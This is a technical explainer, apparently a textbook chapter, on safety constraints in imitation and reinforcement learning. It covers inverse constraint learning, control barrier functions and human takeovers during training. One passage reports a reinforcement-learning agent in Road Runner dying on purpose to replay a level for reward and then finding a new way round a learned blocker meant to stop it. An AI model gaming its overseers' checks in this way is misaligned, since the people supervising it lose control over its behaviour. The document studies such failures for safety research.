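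These methods use rules as advice and as reward, even when the rules are worded as absolute prohibitions. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution mostly explains the reasons for good behavior and adds a short list of things the model must never do. Training makes the model less likely to do them, but blocking those actions would require a separate system that checks what the model does. The adviser problem also applies here, because the model that grades the answers may misread a principle in the same way as the model it trains.

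### Conflicts, gaps and literal compliance

Two sensible rules can require opposite actions. When a passenger asked Jev to stop, slowing down could bring the car behind too close, but much of this conflict came from poor prediction of what that car would do. With the simple prediction, which assumes the car behind never brakes, slowing down looked dangerous in 36% of decisions, and Jev stopped in only 90 of 100 cases. With the network's prediction of how the driver behind would react, slowing down looked dangerous in 9% of decisions, and Jev stopped every time.

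Better forecasts can't settle every conflict between rules. Suppose the braking car is moving at 12 m/s and an obstacle appears 11 m ahead, which is too close to stop. If "never hit anything" and "never leave the lane" are both hard blocks, no action is allowed. Alshiekh and colleagues mention keeping to the correct lane as a rule that a shield could enforce. An engineer who includes that rule should decide in advance to drop it when braking can't prevent a collision. Calculating the safe situations before the car drives helps the engineer find where the rules allow no action.

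Gaps in a rule are harder to notice. Qu and colleagues label an action dangerous if it brings the time to collision below 1.5 seconds, a limit that US highway authorities use to count near misses. This limit would work as a rule for when to brake in town, but it would fail on a highway. A car that decelerates at 6 m/s² needs to start braking v/12 seconds before it would reach a stopped obstacle, where v is its speed in m/s. That is 1 second at 12 m/s but 2.5 seconds at 30 m/s. Above 18 m/s, a driver who waited for the 1.5-second limit would crash. A rule based on stopping distance fixes this problem, but it still fails on ice unless the car can measure how slippery the road is.

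A policy can also follow a rule exactly and still be useless. The rules a shield enforces all have the form "something bad never happens", and a car can satisfy "never hit anything" by staying parked. Some of Jev's failures were of this kind. After a request to slow down, the car sometimes came almost to a standstill.

A system can also crash rarely but fail to follow instructions. When GPT-4o-mini made the decisions instead of Jev, using the same predictions, it crashed in only 2.2% of merges, but it mostly did not follow requests to stop and averaged about 20 m/s after receiving them. Judged by collisions alone, it would have seemed slightly safer than Jev.

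## Inferring safety limits from safe behavior

Experts obey some safety limits that they can't write down. A surgeon knows how far a piece of tissue will stretch but may be unable to give the limit in millimetres, and a driver leaves a gap behind the car ahead that depends on speed, traffic and weather without calculating it. *Inverse constraint learning* tries to work out such limits using only recordings of experts staying within them.

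In the standard version of the problem, the learner knows the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. The expert maximizes the return while keeping c(s, a) ≤ 0 at every decision, where a positive c means the action breaks the limit. The learner has to find c from the expert's trajectories, without seeing any values of c or examples of violations.

A learner can infer safety limits from safe behavior because experts pass up rewards. If a competent expert declined an available higher-reward action, that action may be forbidden. Suppose the driver of the braking car is in a hurry, and the reward is 1 point for every metre the car coasts before braking fully. The learner is given the car's position and speed but isn't told that the object 20 m ahead is solid. The driver coasts for 8 m, brakes, and stops just as the car reaches the object. Coasting for 9 m would have earned another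 point, but the driver didn't do it, so the learner marks "11 m away at 12 m/s" as forbidden.

Experts waste a little time, so a faster route they didn't take isn't always evidence of a safety limit. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume only that a demonstration is at most a set proportion worse than the best safe one. If a trip took 33 seconds and the driver is never more than 10% slower than the best safe trip, that best trip takes at least 30 seconds. A 29-second route must therefore break a limit, but we can't tell whether a 31-second route does.

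### The learned limit includes the braking distance

At 11 m and 12 m/s, the car hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that an ideal version of inverse constraint learning finds the larger set of situations from which failure is inevitable, which control engineers call the *backward reachable tube*. An expert who avoids failure never enters the tube, so forbidding the whole tube wouldn't change any of the expert's choices. We therefore can't tell from safe recordings whether a driver is avoiding only collisions or also every situation that inevitably leads to one.

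For the car, the tube contains the gaps shorter than v²/12, the same ones a hand-written shield rules out, so learning it gives a warning while braking can still help. But the tube depends on the machine the expert was using. The limit learned on a dry road would let the car get as close as 12 m at 12 m/s. On the damp road the car needs 14.4 m to stop, so it would crash. The rule "don't touch the obstacle" is simpler and correct on both roads, but the recordings aren't enough to identify it.

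### Two ways to search for the limit

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* searches by trial. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with an agent crossing a grid. At first the agent knows of no limits and takes the shortest path to the goal. The expert went another way, so the learner marks the part of the path that the expert avoided as forbidden. The agent then finds the shortest path that respects this limit, and the process repeats until its path matches the expert's. In symbols, the two alternating steps are

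π = the policy with the highest J(π, r) for which J(π, c) ≤ ε

c = the limit with the highest J(π, c) − J(expert, c)

where J adds up the reward or the violations over a trajectory, on average. If ε is zero, the policy may never break the limit. If ε is larger, it may break the limit sometimes. An ε of 0.01 collisions per trip, for example, permits one collision in every hundred trips, which is not a constraint in the strict sense.

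Liu and colleagues write that most methods assume a known reward because many combinations of reward and limit can explain the same behavior. A driver who brakes early may be respecting a limit or may dislike braking hard.

*Constrained inverse optimal control* can infer a limit without trials. It uses the *KKT conditions* (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) to search for a limit that would make the recorded trajectory the best one available. For example, a walker who wants to get as high as possible stops either at a summit or at a fence. If the ground still rises where the walker stopped, there must be a fence. If the ground is level, there may or may not be one.

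For a single choice x, the conditions are

r′(x) = λ · c′(x),  c(x) ≤ 0,  λ ≥ 0,  λ · c(x) = 0

where r′ is the slope of the reward, c′ is the slope of the limit and λ is the force with which the limit pushes back. The first condition requires this push to cancel whatever slope remains in the reward. The second requires the expert to obey the limit. The third allows the limit to push the expert back but never forward, and the last rules out any push from a limit that the expert isn't touching.

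Let x be the distance the driver coasts before braking, and suppose the limit is x ≤ θ, with θ unknown. The reward is x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. For the recorded choice x = 8 to be optimal, the limit must cancel that slope, so λ = 1 and the driver is at the limit. A single recording therefore gives θ = 8.

Suppose the driver also dislikes late braking, and the true reward is x − x²/16. Its slope at 8 m is zero, so λ is also zero. The driver stopped coasting by preference, so the recording shows only that θ is at least 8. A learner that assumed the first reward would mistake this preference for a safety limit.

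For a whole trajectory, the same conditions apply at every decision, with extra multipliers that keep the motion physically possible, so the engineer usually needs the machine's equations of motion. In *Counterfactual KKT: Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) try to remove that requirement without adding dangerous trials.

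| Approach | Reward | Motion of the machine | Form of the limit | Unsafe behavior during learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse constrained reinforcement learning | Usually known | Trials or a simulator | Any, including a neural network | Unfinished policies break the limit, or a stored dataset may contain violations |
| Constrained inverse optimal control | Known and smooth | Known equations | Usually a formula with a few unknown numbers | None |
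| Counterfactual KKT | Known and smooth | A network trained on safe demonstrations | A neural network | Only in the network's predictions |

### Counterfactual KKT

A *counterfactual* here is something the expert could have done but didn't. The method works as follows:

1. Train a network on the expert's recordings to predict the next situation from the current situation and action.
2. Take 24 consecutive decisions from a demonstration and make 64 altered versions by adding random changes to the actions. Use the network to predict where each version leads.
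3. Add up the reward for each version, plus an estimate of what could be earned afterwards. Keep the versions that score higher than the expert's own actions.
4. Train a second network, the constraint model, to give the kept versions positive values on average and the expert's situations values at or just below zero. This training also penalizes departures from a simplified form of the KKT conditions on the expert's recordings.

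Without the estimate in step 3, a simulated walking robot could score well by lunging forward, even if it fell over right after the 24 decisions.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the expert is optimal, and the model of the machine and the estimate of later reward are perfect, every version kept in step 3 breaks the limit somewhere. If one didn't, the expert could have followed it safely, continued in the best safe way and earned more, so the expert wouldn't have been optimal. Zhang and colleagues don't expect the three conditions to hold exactly. When they checked the kept versions against the true limits in five simulated tasks, between 92% and 100% contained a violation.

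Counterfactual KKT was compared mainly with ICSDICE, an earlier method that learns from stored data, including behavior that may break the limit. In four simulated mazes, robots spent 14% to 21% of the time in forbidden areas when using limits learned by ICSDICE, and 4% to 9% when using limits learned by Counterfactual KKT. Even with a planner that knew the true limits, the robot spent up to 6% of the time there because it cut across corners.

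The next table gives the average number of violations in 1,000 steps for simulated walking and running robots, over ten training runs.

| Robot | Hidden limit | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-legged | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Four-legged | Joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopping | Angle of the foot joint | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Running | Position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Two-legged | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

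The results varied so much between runs that chance could explain the improvement for the running robot. Even the best result averaged nearly three violations per 1,000 steps, which would be far too many if each were a torn artery. The constraint model learned the limit without unsafe data, but in these tests the robots' final policies learned from a mixed dataset that included violations, after the model had filtered out the steps it judged unsafe.

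Both parts of the training are necessary. Trained on only the counterfactuals, the constraint model ranked situations by danger well but rejected everything in the mixed dataset. The running robot then had no violations because it hardly moved. Trained with only the KKT conditions, the model was too permissive in four of the five tasks.

The method also depends heavily on having an accurate reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a network that predicted its values, violations by the running robot rose from 54.3 to 133.5. Training the network to match the reward's slopes as well reduced them to 51.1, but someone who doesn't know the reward wouldn't have those slopes. For the four-legged robot with limited joint speeds, violations were still 67.0 with the slopes matched, compared with 15.3 for the true reward.

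If the engineer already knows the form of the limit, much less data may be enough. Using one trajectory per task, Zhang and colleagues recovered the unknown number exactly for a simulated drone that had to stay a certain distance from an obstacle. For the running robot, they estimated the boundary at −2.98, close to the true value of −3. For a four-legged robot with the same boundary, they estimated −2.05, probably because its demonstrations were further from optimal.

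### Barrier functions

A learned limit needs something to enforce it. A *control barrier function* h gives each situation a number that is zero or positive if the situation is safe and negative if it isn't. For the braking car, a suitable function is

h = d − v²/(2a)

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed and a is the strongest braking available. At 20 m and 12 m/s, h is 20 − 144/12 = 8. At 20 m and 18 m/s, h is 20 − 324/12 = −7, so the car will crash even if it brakes fully.

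The function also limits how quickly the car may use up its margin. At every safe situation there must be an action for which

(rate of change of h) + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is a function that shrinks to zero as h does. Suppose α(h) = h, so the margin may fall by at most its own size per second. When the car brakes at u, its margin falls by v(1 − u/6) per second. At 20 m and 12 m/s, the margin is 8, so the car has to brake at 2 m/s² or more. At 14 m the margin is 2 and the car has to brake at 5 m/s², and at 12 m it has to brake fully. A *safety filter* makes the smallest change to the policy's action that meets this condition. If the policy brakes at 1 m/s² when the car is 20 m away, the filter raises the braking to 2. If the policy brakes at 4, the filter does nothing.

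A car that starts with h ≥ 0 and always meets the condition stays safe, provided that h and the equations of motion are correct.

For other machines, the formula for h may be hard to find. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, train a network to serve as h. They start with the equations of motion, expert demonstrations and a reference controller that heads for the goal regardless of danger. In simulation, they run this controller with the current filter and train a classifier to distinguish the situations it visits from those in the demonstrations. They use the classifier to label new simulated runs as safe or unsafe, train h on the labels, and repeat.

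In three of Yang and Sibai's four simulated tasks, the resulting filters allowed collisions in at most 1.8% of runs. In the fourth, flying a drone without hitting the ground, the collision rate was 17.1%, compared with 1.5% for a filter trained on the true safety labels. To save time, they had trained the barrier function only in the last round. Training it in every round reduced the drone's collision rate to 9.3%. Performance also depended heavily on the cutoff score above which they counted a situation as unsafe. They recommend trying several cutoffs on validation data, but choosing the best one requires someone who can recognize a failure.

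### Trading caution against reward

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, don't infer the limit at all. They maximize the reward while keeping the policy's choices close to the expert's. Their later method, SafeQIL, which Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) describe in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, gives the policy more freedom. A network estimates the probability φ that a situation comes from the demonstrations. In outline, each step then counts as

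φ · r + (1 − φ) · ln φ

where r is the ordinary reward. If r is 1, a familiar situation with φ = 0.9 is worth 0.89, while an unfamiliar one with φ = 0.1 is worth −1.97. SafeQIL also discourages the policy from valuing an unfamiliar situation more highly than a similar demonstrated one. The policy can still pass through unfamiliar situations, and it learns to return to familiar ones.

A person controlled simulated robots with a keyboard to record 40 demonstrations of each of four tasks. In the table, the first number is the reward and the second is the cost of safety violations. The VICRL method infers the limit explicitly, and the policy in the third column learned from the reward alone.

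| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | Reward alone | Human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a goal | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons with a car | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push a box with a car | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced safety violations by 30% to 93% compared with learning from the reward alone. VICRL had fewer violations than SafeQIL in three tasks, but achieved much less in two of them. The human demonstrator had no violations in any task and earned more reward than SafeQIL in three. In the two car tasks, the safer policies mostly failed to complete the task. SafeQIL learns partly by trial and error, so it breaks the safety limits during training.

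### Asking people to show what is too close

Recordings of safe behavior don't show where danger begins, but people may be able to demonstrate this boundary safely. *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents SECURE, a method in which users provide examples of *near-dangerous* situations. These must surround the danger so that the robot can't reach it without passing through one of them. For a robot serving coffee, a person moves an arm toward the stationary robot until it feels too close, or tilts the cup until the coffee might spill.

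A network learns a barrier function that is positive for the safe examples and negative for the near-dangerous ones. When the robot is working, SECURE draws several actions from the policy, discards those that would reduce the function's value too quickly, and averages the rest. If the average isn't safe, SECURE uses the safe action nearest to it.

In a simulated task where a car had to avoid 16 others, dangerous cases fell from 75.4% with ordinary imitation to 4.2% with SECURE, and the car completed the task about equally often with either method. A real robot cutting food beside a person was dangerous in all ten trials without SECURE and in none of ten with it, though ten trials without an accident are compatible with a true accident rate as high as 26%.

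Twelve people then taught a robot to place a coffee cup, each in less than an hour. On average, they rated safety and task performance highest when the robot combined a policy trained on everyone's demonstrations with a barrier function trained only on each participant's own. One participant described a personal barrier as "exactly how I defined my comfort zone". The study was too small for the differences in ratings to be statistically significant.

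SECURE assumes that every situation in the task demonstrations is safe and that the robot can predict the results of its actions. Yang and colleagues report that SECURE worked well in two simulated tasks even with up to half of the safety labels reversed. That is hard to explain, because reversing half of a balanced set of labels at random leaves no information about which situations are safe.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that people can't safely demonstrate nearly dangerous situations in some domains, such as driving. A driver could park a car uncomfortably close to a wall, but that wouldn't show how much more room the car needs at 12 m/s.

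### How the inference goes wrong

Several safety limits can fit the same recordings. If every demonstration starts at 12 m/s, "start braking no later than 12 m from the obstacle" fits as well as "start braking when the stopping distance equals the gap". At 18 m/s, a car that waits until 12 m to brake hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging onto a highway, where a safe gap may be smaller in slow, dense traffic and must be larger in bad weather. Recordings from a single rush hour in dry weather would not show how the safe gap changes with these conditions.

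One way to choose among possible limits is to rule out any that are incompatible with the demonstrations, then pick the one that makes the demonstrations most probable (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021, *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*). *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) describes a related method that ranks the candidates when the demonstrations cover too few situations to show which is right.

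Choosing the limits that make an expert's recorded behaviour most likely favours strict limits. Suppose an expert takes one of ten equally good routes. If nothing is forbidden, the chance of that choice is 1 in 10. If a limit forbids four of the other routes, the chance is 1 in 6, and if it forbids all nine, the choice is certain. With only a few recordings, this method may forbid everything the expert happened not to do.

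Habits also make the learned limit too strict. A driver who habitually stops 5 m short of an obstacle appears to need a gap of 17 m at 12 m/s. If an obstacle appears 13 m ahead at that speed, the car is already beyond the learned limit. A filter that enforces this limit may find no permitted action, even though full braking would stop the car with 1 m to spare. Yang and Sibai make a similar point about experts who depart from the reference controller when safety doesn't require it.

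Flawed experts can make the inferred limits too strict or too loose. A slow or clumsy expert needlessly passes up rewards, and the learner wrongly infers that the actions that would have earned them are forbidden. A lucky expert takes risks that happen to end well, which makes the limits too loose. For example, a driver who passes a parked van every morning too fast to stop for a child will produce only safe recordings until a child steps out. These methods treat every situation in those recordings as allowed, so they would learn that passing the van at that speed is safe.

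### Which guarantees survive

If a recording is safe, any proposed hard limit that it breaks must be wrong. This holds even if the reward is wrong, the expert is slow and the learned model is poor, as long as the sensors are accurate. However, inferring that an action must be forbidden because the expert chose not to take it depends on the reward, the model and the expert's skill.

Better-scoring counterfactuals are guaranteed to break the limit only if the learned model is accurate. A model that underestimates the time needed to steer around an obstacle will predict that a detour is faster than the expert's route, and mark the detour as forbidden when it is only slow. This error is most likely far from the demonstrations, where the model has no data.

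Zhang and colleagues prove a weaker result for cases where the form of the limit is known and only a number is missing. A small error in the model's parameters changes the estimated number by roughly a fixed multiple of that error. The proof assumes a smooth model and a well-behaved solution. The multiple can be large, and the result doesn't cover large errors or limits represented by a neural network.

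The barrier function's guarantee can still hold with weak brakes if the engineer assumes them from the start, as with a shield. Calculating h with braking of 5 m/s² instead of 6 reduces the margin from 8 to 5.6 at a distance of 20 m and a speed of 12 m/s. A network trained on examples has no such guarantee unless someone proves that it meets the barrier condition everywhere.

### Telling a habit from a limit

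An engineer can test whether a driver's extra 5 m is a habit by changing something that should affect only habits or only limits. Offering the driver a larger reward for arriving quickly may shrink a habit, but a real limit should stay the same. If the car has weaker brakes, the limit should move by the amount predicted from the stopping distance, from 12 m to 14.4 m in the damp-road example.

Recordings from several experts also help, because their habits differ but the physical limit is the same. If three drivers regularly stop 5 m, 3 m and 0.5 m short of the obstacle, the necessary margin is at most 0.5 m, unless the third driver is just lucky. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026), a robot inferred a partner's physical limits by watching the partner work with a demonstrator. In one two-arm task, the robot's error fell from 0.190 with one demonstration to 0.009 with eight, on a scale where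 0 means every limit is correct.

Other measurements can distinguish limits that look the same in the recorded motion. The first few centimetres of a door swinging on a hinge look much like a drawer sliding out. *Inferring geometric constraints in human demonstrations* (2018) uses force and twist measurements to tell such cases apart. In surgery, a force sensor could show whether the surgeon stopped pulling because the tissue was tight or because the instrument was already where it needed to be. But *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) notes that practised demonstrators may make too little contact to provide this information, so its robot makes exploratory movements to find which constraint applies.

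Failures are the most direct evidence of where safety limits lie. Prabhakar and Billard (2021), in *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations*, learn a barrier function from both successful and failed attempts. They mark every point in a failed attempt as unsafe, but let the learner overrule the mark where successful attempts pass through the same place. The points that remain marked unsafe are probably the ones that caused the failure. Users can also rank the attempts by safety, much as people rank demonstrations to teach a reward. In a small simulation, the method located an obstacle without being given its position, but they had not yet tested it on a real wheelchair, its intended use.

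When failures are unacceptable, an engineer can use a simulator to test an action that the driver avoided. If the simulated car coasts a metre further before braking and still stops in time, the driver braked early out of habit rather than necessity, assuming the simulated brakes match the real ones. Testing this on a real car requires someone who can take over while there is still room to stop.

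## Letting an expert take over during training

If a supervisor can take over in time, an engineer can train a policy on the real machine and learn from the policy's mistakes before they cause harm. The policy acts until the supervisor sees danger approaching. In a *takeover*, the supervisor replaces the policy's action with their own, steers the machine back to safety and returns control. The engineer retrains the policy on the records and repeats the process. Takeovers produce corrections to the errors this particular policy makes, rather than to errors that somebody designed to disturb an expert.

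### From DAgger to human-controlled takeovers

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's own trajectories.
2. Let the policy act, and have the expert name the right action for every situation it reaches.
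3. Add these pairs to the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
4. Repeat, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In an optional version, the expert chooses all of the actions in the first round, perhaps half in the second and a quarter in the third. This keeps a bad early policy from reaching situations that a better one never would. Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough data in each round, training for a number of rounds roughly proportional to the horizon produces a policy that copies the expert well in the situations the policy itself reaches. This prevents errors from compounding.

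They tested DAgger in video games, where crashes are harmless. On a road, the second step is dangerous because the expert names actions without controlling the car. Suppose the policy coasts toward the obstacle while a driver presses a brake pedal that records the presses but doesn't slow the car. The dataset gains 20 correct labels, but the car hits the obstacle. The labels may also be poor, because a driver who presses the pedal for 4 m/s² and feels no braking will press harder, and the pedal will record 6 m/s². In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) gave both problems as reasons for changing the method.

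In HG-DAgger, the human decides when to take over and then has full control until handing it back. The policy learns from the human's actions during these periods. The method also learns a threshold for the policy's uncertainty, which helps predict where the trained policy will perform badly. Kelly and colleagues report better driving than with DAgger or behavior cloning, in simulation and on a real car, although the real car only had to drive along a straight road.

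HG-DAgger requires somebody to watch constantly. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) instead has the machine request help when a situation is unfamiliar or the policy seems likely to fail, within a limit on the supervisor's time. The supervisor can do other work between requests, but nobody is watching if the machine fails to detect a danger.

### Replacing the supervisor with a learned blocker

A supervisor could also train their own replacement. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this in three Atari games in *Trial without Error*, aiming to complete reinforcement learning without a single catastrophe. They defined a catastrophe as anything the supervisor considers unacceptable even at the start of training. The catastrophes were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner.

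For each game, one of the researchers watched every frame at reduced speed for about four and a half hours. Whenever the policy chose a catastrophic action, the researcher substituted a safe one and the policy received a penalty. The team then trained a network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. It replaced the researcher for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, which ran at full speed. The team set the Blocker's threshold to avoid missing catastrophes, which meant more false alarms.

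The policies learned Pong and Space Invaders without a catastrophe. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one death every 200 frames without oversight to one every 10,000. An earlier Blocker for that game seemed to work for 16 million frames, but then the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. By dying at the right moment, the policy could replay part of the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. The Blocker recognized the usual way of dying to replay the level, so the policy eventually found another, which was to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 human-labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

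A large penalty without blocking did not work, even in Pong. After mastering the game, the policy would stop avoiding the forbidden bottom of the screen and have to relearn to avoid it. Its probability of making the forbidden move was sometimes as low as one in a billion and sometimes 30%. The Blocker therefore had to stay in place as long as the policy was still learning.

The supervisor's time also grows as the policy improves. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

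(time per observation) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed)

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or about 4.4 hours. Once the policy had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Because of this curse of rarity, researchers starting with that policy would have needed about 110 days of continuous watching to collect the same 120 examples.

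### What a takeover teaches

The Blocker learned only which actions to forbid. Later methods learn more from each takeover, mainly in three ways. Suppose the car is still coasting at 12 m/s, 14 m from the obstacle, when the driver takes over and brakes at 6 m/s².

HG-DAgger copies the correction by adding one more pair to the dataset, "at 14 m and 12 m/s, brake at 6". It does not use the information that the policy was coasting.

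RLIF, introduced by Luo and colleagues in 2023, learns from the fact that the driver intervened. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes RLIF as turning the start of a takeover into a negative reward and training the policy by reinforcement learning. If the penalty is 1 and a reward counts 10% less for each decision it is delayed, coasting at 14 m is worth −1. Coasting one decision earlier, at 15.2 m, is worth −0.9 if the policy would go on coasting. The driver's braking doesn't have to be good, because the policy learns to avoid being interrupted.

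Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) uses both the rejected action and the correction. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, use a version in which a network Q learns values by minimizing

(Q(s, human's action) − 1)² + (Q(s, policy's action) + 1)²

for every decision during a takeover. At 14 m, braking therefore moves toward a value of 1 and coasting toward −1. For all recorded decisions, training also pulls the value toward γ times the highest value available in the next situation. With γ = 0.9, coasting at 15.2 m gets a value of 0.9, because it leads to 14 m, where braking is worth 1. At 16.4 m, coasting gets 0.81. A few human decisions can thus provide values for many situations in which nobody intervened, and no one has to write a reward. Peng and colleagues also train the policy to copy the corrections, which keeps it close to what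 the human did.

These methods differ most when the correction is poor. To stop within 14 m, the driver must brake at 5.1 m/s² or more. If a startled driver brakes at only 4 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at 5.7 m/s. Copying teaches the policy to brake at 4 m/s², and PVP assigns that action a value of 1. RLIF still penalizes the coasting but doesn't treat the weak braking as good. π∗0.6, the robot policy trained on advantage labels, has the same weakness as PVP because it labels every correction as good.

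In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) object to rewarding expert actions automatically, because this assumes that the expert is always right. They score the expert's actions and the policy's with the same reward, so the policy can learn to do better than the expert. Their method needs a hand-written reward, which PVP and RLIF avoid.

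Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, choose a compromise. They copy each correction with a weight of

exp(Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, policy's action))

The expert's action gets a weight of 2.7 if it seems better by 1 and 0.37 if it seems worse by 1. A poor correction therefore has less influence, provided the network has already learned enough to identify it as poor.

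### Noticing danger and correcting it

RLIF's approach makes sense because noticing danger takes only a yes-or-no judgment, which is often easier than finding the right action, strength and timing to correct it. A passenger who has never driven on ice can see that the car is sliding toward a wall, but may not know how far to turn the wheel. In the Atari experiment, the supervisors needed no skill at the games. Saunders and colleagues had chosen only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, for instance by moving the paddle up.

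Many dangers don't allow this. A player often loses a point in Pong because of an error made hundreds of frames earlier. A passenger may see nothing wrong when the braking car is 11 m from the obstacle at 12 m/s, although it is already too late to stop. To recognize the danger early enough, the passenger needs the same knowledge of stopping distances that braking well requires. In surgery, a trainee may notice bleeding as quickly as a surgeon, but perhaps only the surgeon noticed that the previous cut was too deep.

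Supervisors can also see danger where there is none. Abouelazm and colleagues note that a person can't fully tell what a policy is about to do, and may interrupt it just before it recovers. If a nervous driver takes over whenever another car comes within 30 m, a policy trained with RLIF will learn to stay at least 30 m away from other cars.

### A car and two robots trained in the real world

*From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) used takeovers to train a vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among ordinary pedestrians, bicycles and cars. The method combines PVP with a network that predicts a range of possible values rather than a single number. The policy started from scratch and received no reward. Its inputs were the vehicle's speed and position in the lane, 240 distances to surrounding objects and the next 30 points on the route, and it controlled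 steering and acceleration. The driver could take over at any time with a button, the wheel or the pedals.

Training lasted 100,000 decisions, which would take 2.8 hours at ten a second, although Li and colleagues report about two. For the first 10,000 decisions, the vehicle behaved almost at random and the driver took over often. The vehicle gradually learned to drive straight, but its speed was unsteady. At around 50,000 decisions, the researchers added more pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and takeovers rose sharply before falling again. By 80,000 decisions, the vehicle could complete the route alone. It also drove a second route it had not trained on, passing a stationary vehicle and getting through a busy intersection.

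Li and colleagues report the amount of human control only for their simulator, where they also compared methods. The safety cost in the table is the number of collisions during training, and success means reaching the destination in a test drive.

| Method | Decisions by a human | All decisions | Safety cost in training | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavior cloning | 50,000 | 50,000 | 23 | 0% |
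| HG-DAgger | 34,900 | 50,000 | 56 | 30% |
| Copying with extra weight on takeovers | 37,100 | 50,000 | 49 | 70% |
| PVP | 15,700 | 50,000 | 34 | 80% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 14,800 | 50,000 | 32 | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0 | 1,000,000 | 7,440 | 77% |

The two methods that learn from rejected actions did better than the two copying methods and needed less than half as much human control. The difference between 80% and 83% is small enough to be due to chance. Takeovers did not prevent every accident. The human drivers had 23 collisions in 50,000 decisions, perhaps because nothing was at stake in a simulator. After training, the best policy still averaged 0.31 crashes per test drive.

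In the March 2025 study of mobile robots, Peng and colleagues used much less supervision. They trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot to follow a person, and they also trained the delivery robot to move down a corridor while avoiding obstacles. Each policy started from scratch and trained for 2,000 decisions, at five per second, which took about 7 minutes of supervision. Including equipment delays, every run finished within 15 minutes.

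The next table gives the corridor results, with 20 trials of each task. The cloned policy learned from about 2,000 human decisions, at least as many as the takeover policy did.

| Task | Behavior cloning | Takeovers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move straight ahead | 25% | 100% |
| Avoid a fixed obstacle | 50% | 85% |
| Avoid a moving person | 45% | 90% |
| Stop for a person who suddenly appears | 60% | 100% |

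The cloned policy often got stuck facing a wall, a situation that competent human operators rarely demonstrate. The four-legged robot also had to follow a person who immediately walked off to the side, which nobody had done during training. The cloned policy lost the person in all 20 trials, and the takeover policy in none. Twenty successful emergency stops are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%, so the result is promising for a delivery robot but not enough for a car.

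The methods in these studies train policies much more efficiently than the one in *Trial without Error*. A policy can now learn a useful task from camera images in minutes on a real machine, without slowing the machine down. Neither study shows that a person can prevent every catastrophe during training, which was the original goal.

### The supervisor's reaction time

Saunders and colleagues could slow their games down, but a car's supervisor has to react to a falling ladder in real time. Suppose the supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to notice a problem, decide to act and press the brake. At 12 m/s, the car travels 18 m in that time. If the supervisor starts reacting when the obstacle is 20 m away, the car begins to brake 2 m from it. The car needs 12 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s. Even at the 0.8 seconds that the Atari supervisors took to judge each observation, the car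 would crash, because it would travel 9.6 m before braking and has only 8 m to spare.

To stop in time, the supervisor must start reacting when the obstacle is 30 m away. But a good policy could safely coast for another 18 m, so at 30 m the supervisor has no mistake to react to and must guess whether the policy will brake. If the supervisor waits and the policy doesn't brake, there will be a crash. Taking over every time is safe, but then the records will never include the policy stopping from 13 m, or what a person would do there.

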